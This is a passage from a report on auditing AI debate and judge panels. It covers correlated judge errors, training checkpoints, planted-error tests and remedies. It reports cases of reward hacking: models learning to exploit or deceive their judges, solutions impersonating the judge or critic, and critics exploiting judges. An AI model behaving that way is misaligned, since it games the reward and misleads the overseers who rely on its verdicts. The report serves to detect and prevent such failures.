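Correlation between the judges' errors can have a large effect on verdicts. Suppose each of the five judges accepts 18 per cent of wrong queries. If they erred independently, a majority would accept only about 4 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to about 16 per cent under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated votes. That is only slightly better than a single judge, for five times as much judging.

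Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation among nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority view of 100 people taken as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two other sets of language questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

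Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together. Some of the questions are ambiguous, but the panel was worth only 2.67 independent judges even on questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. Choosing the best judge from each family didn't help, because those seven judges were worth only 1.93 independent ones. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the Claude and Gemini pair was the most correlated. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

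Kohli estimated that the panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the panels of models. That estimate may favour people, since it treats the same people's majority view as the right answer. The experiments also didn't involve debates. Judges who read the same debate see the same misleading arguments, which could make their errors even more correlated.

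Other 2026 work reaches similar conclusions. *RoPoLL* (2026), using a somewhat different measure of correlation, estimates that three judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that majority voting can perform worse than the best possible rule when judges depend on each other. But better rules may not help much in practice. All but one of the established methods that Kohli tested recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlation. The exception recovered more on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

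A panel with a low effective number of independent judges can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check product information for Amazon. These 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, yet their majority vote outperformed every individual judge and agreed with the final labels 95 per cent of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers accepted a label without human review whenever the majority agreed with it. Varying the models helped more than varying the prompts. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8 per cent agreement, compared with 89.9 per cent for one model with three prompts.

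The company should therefore compare the panel with its best single judge on new labelled queries. Results on the old queries would overstate the single judge's accuracy, because the company picked it for doing well on them. The company should also keep the same judges on the panel between audits. In Awuni and colleagues' study of family preference, the choice of judges changed 18.5 per cent of pairwise results compared with a panel balanced across families.

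Disagreement within a panel may be more useful than its majority vote. In Kohli's main experiment, the panel was right 90.9 per cent of the time when unanimous and 63.1 per cent of the time when split. The company could send split verdicts to an analyst, as long as someone also checks a sample of the unanimous ones.

### Repeating the audit during training

A system that passes these tests may fail once the debaters train against the judge. At regular checkpoints, the company should have the current model answer 400 labelled questions. The company should then run the debates and compare the verdicts with the labels using MCC, the measure of agreement used in the training experiments.

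| Checkpoint | Proposer's average reward | Queries that are right | Wrong queries accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.58 | 60% | 19% | 0.64 |
| Middle | 0.67 | 70% | 20% | 0.66 |
| Late | 0.87 | 68% | 70% | 0.34 |

Between the middle and late checkpoints, reward rises sharply while accuracy falls slightly and MCC halves. The proposer has learned to exploit the judge, and the company should go back to the middle checkpoint.

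Comparing reward with accuracy isn't enough. At the start they are nearly equal, at 0.58 and 60 per cent, but the judge is wrongly accepting 30 queries and wrongly rejecting 40. As Zhou shows, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is

(share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share right × share of right answers rejected)

so the two kinds of error can cancel. Zhou also suggests multiplying the first pair of numbers before training to rank systems by risk. For the company this gives 0.4 × 0.19, or about 0.08. For the Qwen model in Zhou's main experiment, which went on to deceive its judge, it was about 0.5.

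If one training run goes well, the next may still go wrong. When Zhou trained a Gemma model five times with the same set-up, the judge became much more lenient in three runs but not in the other two. A second judge that plays no part in the training can reveal a problem, but its approval doesn't rule one out. In another of Zhou's experiments, the share of wrong answers that such a judge accepted rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

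Reading samples of the debates can also reveal problems, and it doesn't require labels. According to Kenton and colleagues, in Google DeepMind's runs without a critic, about 90 per cent of solutions impersonated the judge or the critic by the time training was 30 per cent complete.

The company must keep the labelled questions out of training. Repeatedly using them to choose checkpoints and prompts will also fit the system to those questions, so the company needs a second set that it uses only once, just before release.

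### Questions without known answers

Most questions that managers ask have no labelled answer, and these may be harder than the questions that have one. The company can check the system on the unlabelled questions in several ways, but each misses some kinds of error.

The company can plant errors in queries that seem sound, for example by making one count contracts instead of customers, and see whether the debate exposes them. Attempts to plant an error can fail. When Scarinci and colleagues generated product descriptions that were meant to contradict a given detail, about a fifth of the intended labels were wrong. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, and they don't include mistakes that training has made convincing. The company can measure this difference on its labelled questions. If debate catches 94 per cent of planted errors there but only 82 per cent of the proposer's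 own, then a score of 94 per cent on errors planted in new work probably overstates how many of the proposer's own errors debate will catch. Prompting the proposer to hide a mistake gives a slightly tougher test, though Kenton and colleagues describe their version as relatively mild.

The company can check some answers against later events. If the question is how many customers will renew next quarter, it can wait and count them. But a sound forecast can still turn out wrong, and the result may arrive after the model has been trained on thousands of debates. The company will also tend to learn only about answers that it accepted and used. To find out how often the judge rejects good answers, it has to follow up on some rejected ones, where that is safe.

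Outside tools can check parts of an answer immediately. The company can run a query or compare its total with the accounts. These checks catch a query that crashes or counts revenue twice, but not one that correctly answers a question the manager didn't ask. If the result of the check is also part of the reward, the proposer may learn to satisfy the check instead of the manager.

Experts can review a sample of the system's decisions. For Amazon's product data, Scarinci and colleagues sent an expert all 1,416 cases where the panel contradicted the original label and 400 of the 11,310 where it agreed. The expert overturned 12 of the 400, or 3 per cent. All 12 were among the 300 cases with a split vote; the other 100 were unanimous. Adjusting for the overrepresentation of split votes in the sample gives an error rate of about 2.4 per cent. Reviewing only the contradictions would have missed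 these errors.

If an audit finds no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be about 3 per cent. The company would need about 300 cases without an error to rule out a rate above 1 per cent, and even a sample that size could miss a rare but disastrous mistake. Experts can fall for the same arguments as the judge, so they should work out their own answers before reading the debate.

### Warning signs and remedies

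Some sensible-sounding remedies have failed in training. In experiments without a critic, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions side by side, and the model learned more quickly to exploit the judge. Making the model write its solutions in numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak. A more promising remedy is to have the judge solve the problem without seeing the proposed answer. When Zhou used such a judge's verdicts as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The company should repeat the audit after applying any remedy.

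| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate does no better than the judge alone | The critic is no better than the judge, or the judge doesn't check its claims | Use a stronger critic, or drop the debate | More compute, or no critic to catch errors |
| Judges accept more wrong answers from their own family | Shared errors or family preference | Use a judge from another family | The new judge may be less accurate |
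| Verdicts change when the debaters swap order | The judge favours a position | Judge both orders and treat reversals as undecided | Twice the judging, and many undecided cases |
| The judge accepts wrong answers to problems it can solve | The proposed answer influences the judge | Have the judge write its own answer first | More compute, and worse results on problems the judge can't solve |
| A panel is unanimous on answers known to be wrong | Correlated errors | Use the best single judge and spend the savings on expert review | Expert time |
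| Reward rises while MCC falls | The proposer is exploiting the judge | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then add a critic or a stronger judge | Lost training and slower progress |
| The judge rejects more and more right answers | The critic is exploiting the judge | Shorten critiques or let the proposer reply | Less room to explain subtle flaws, or longer debates |
| Debate catches planted errors but misses natural ones | The planted errors are too easy | Model them on mistakes the system has really made | Expert time to find and copy those mistakes |
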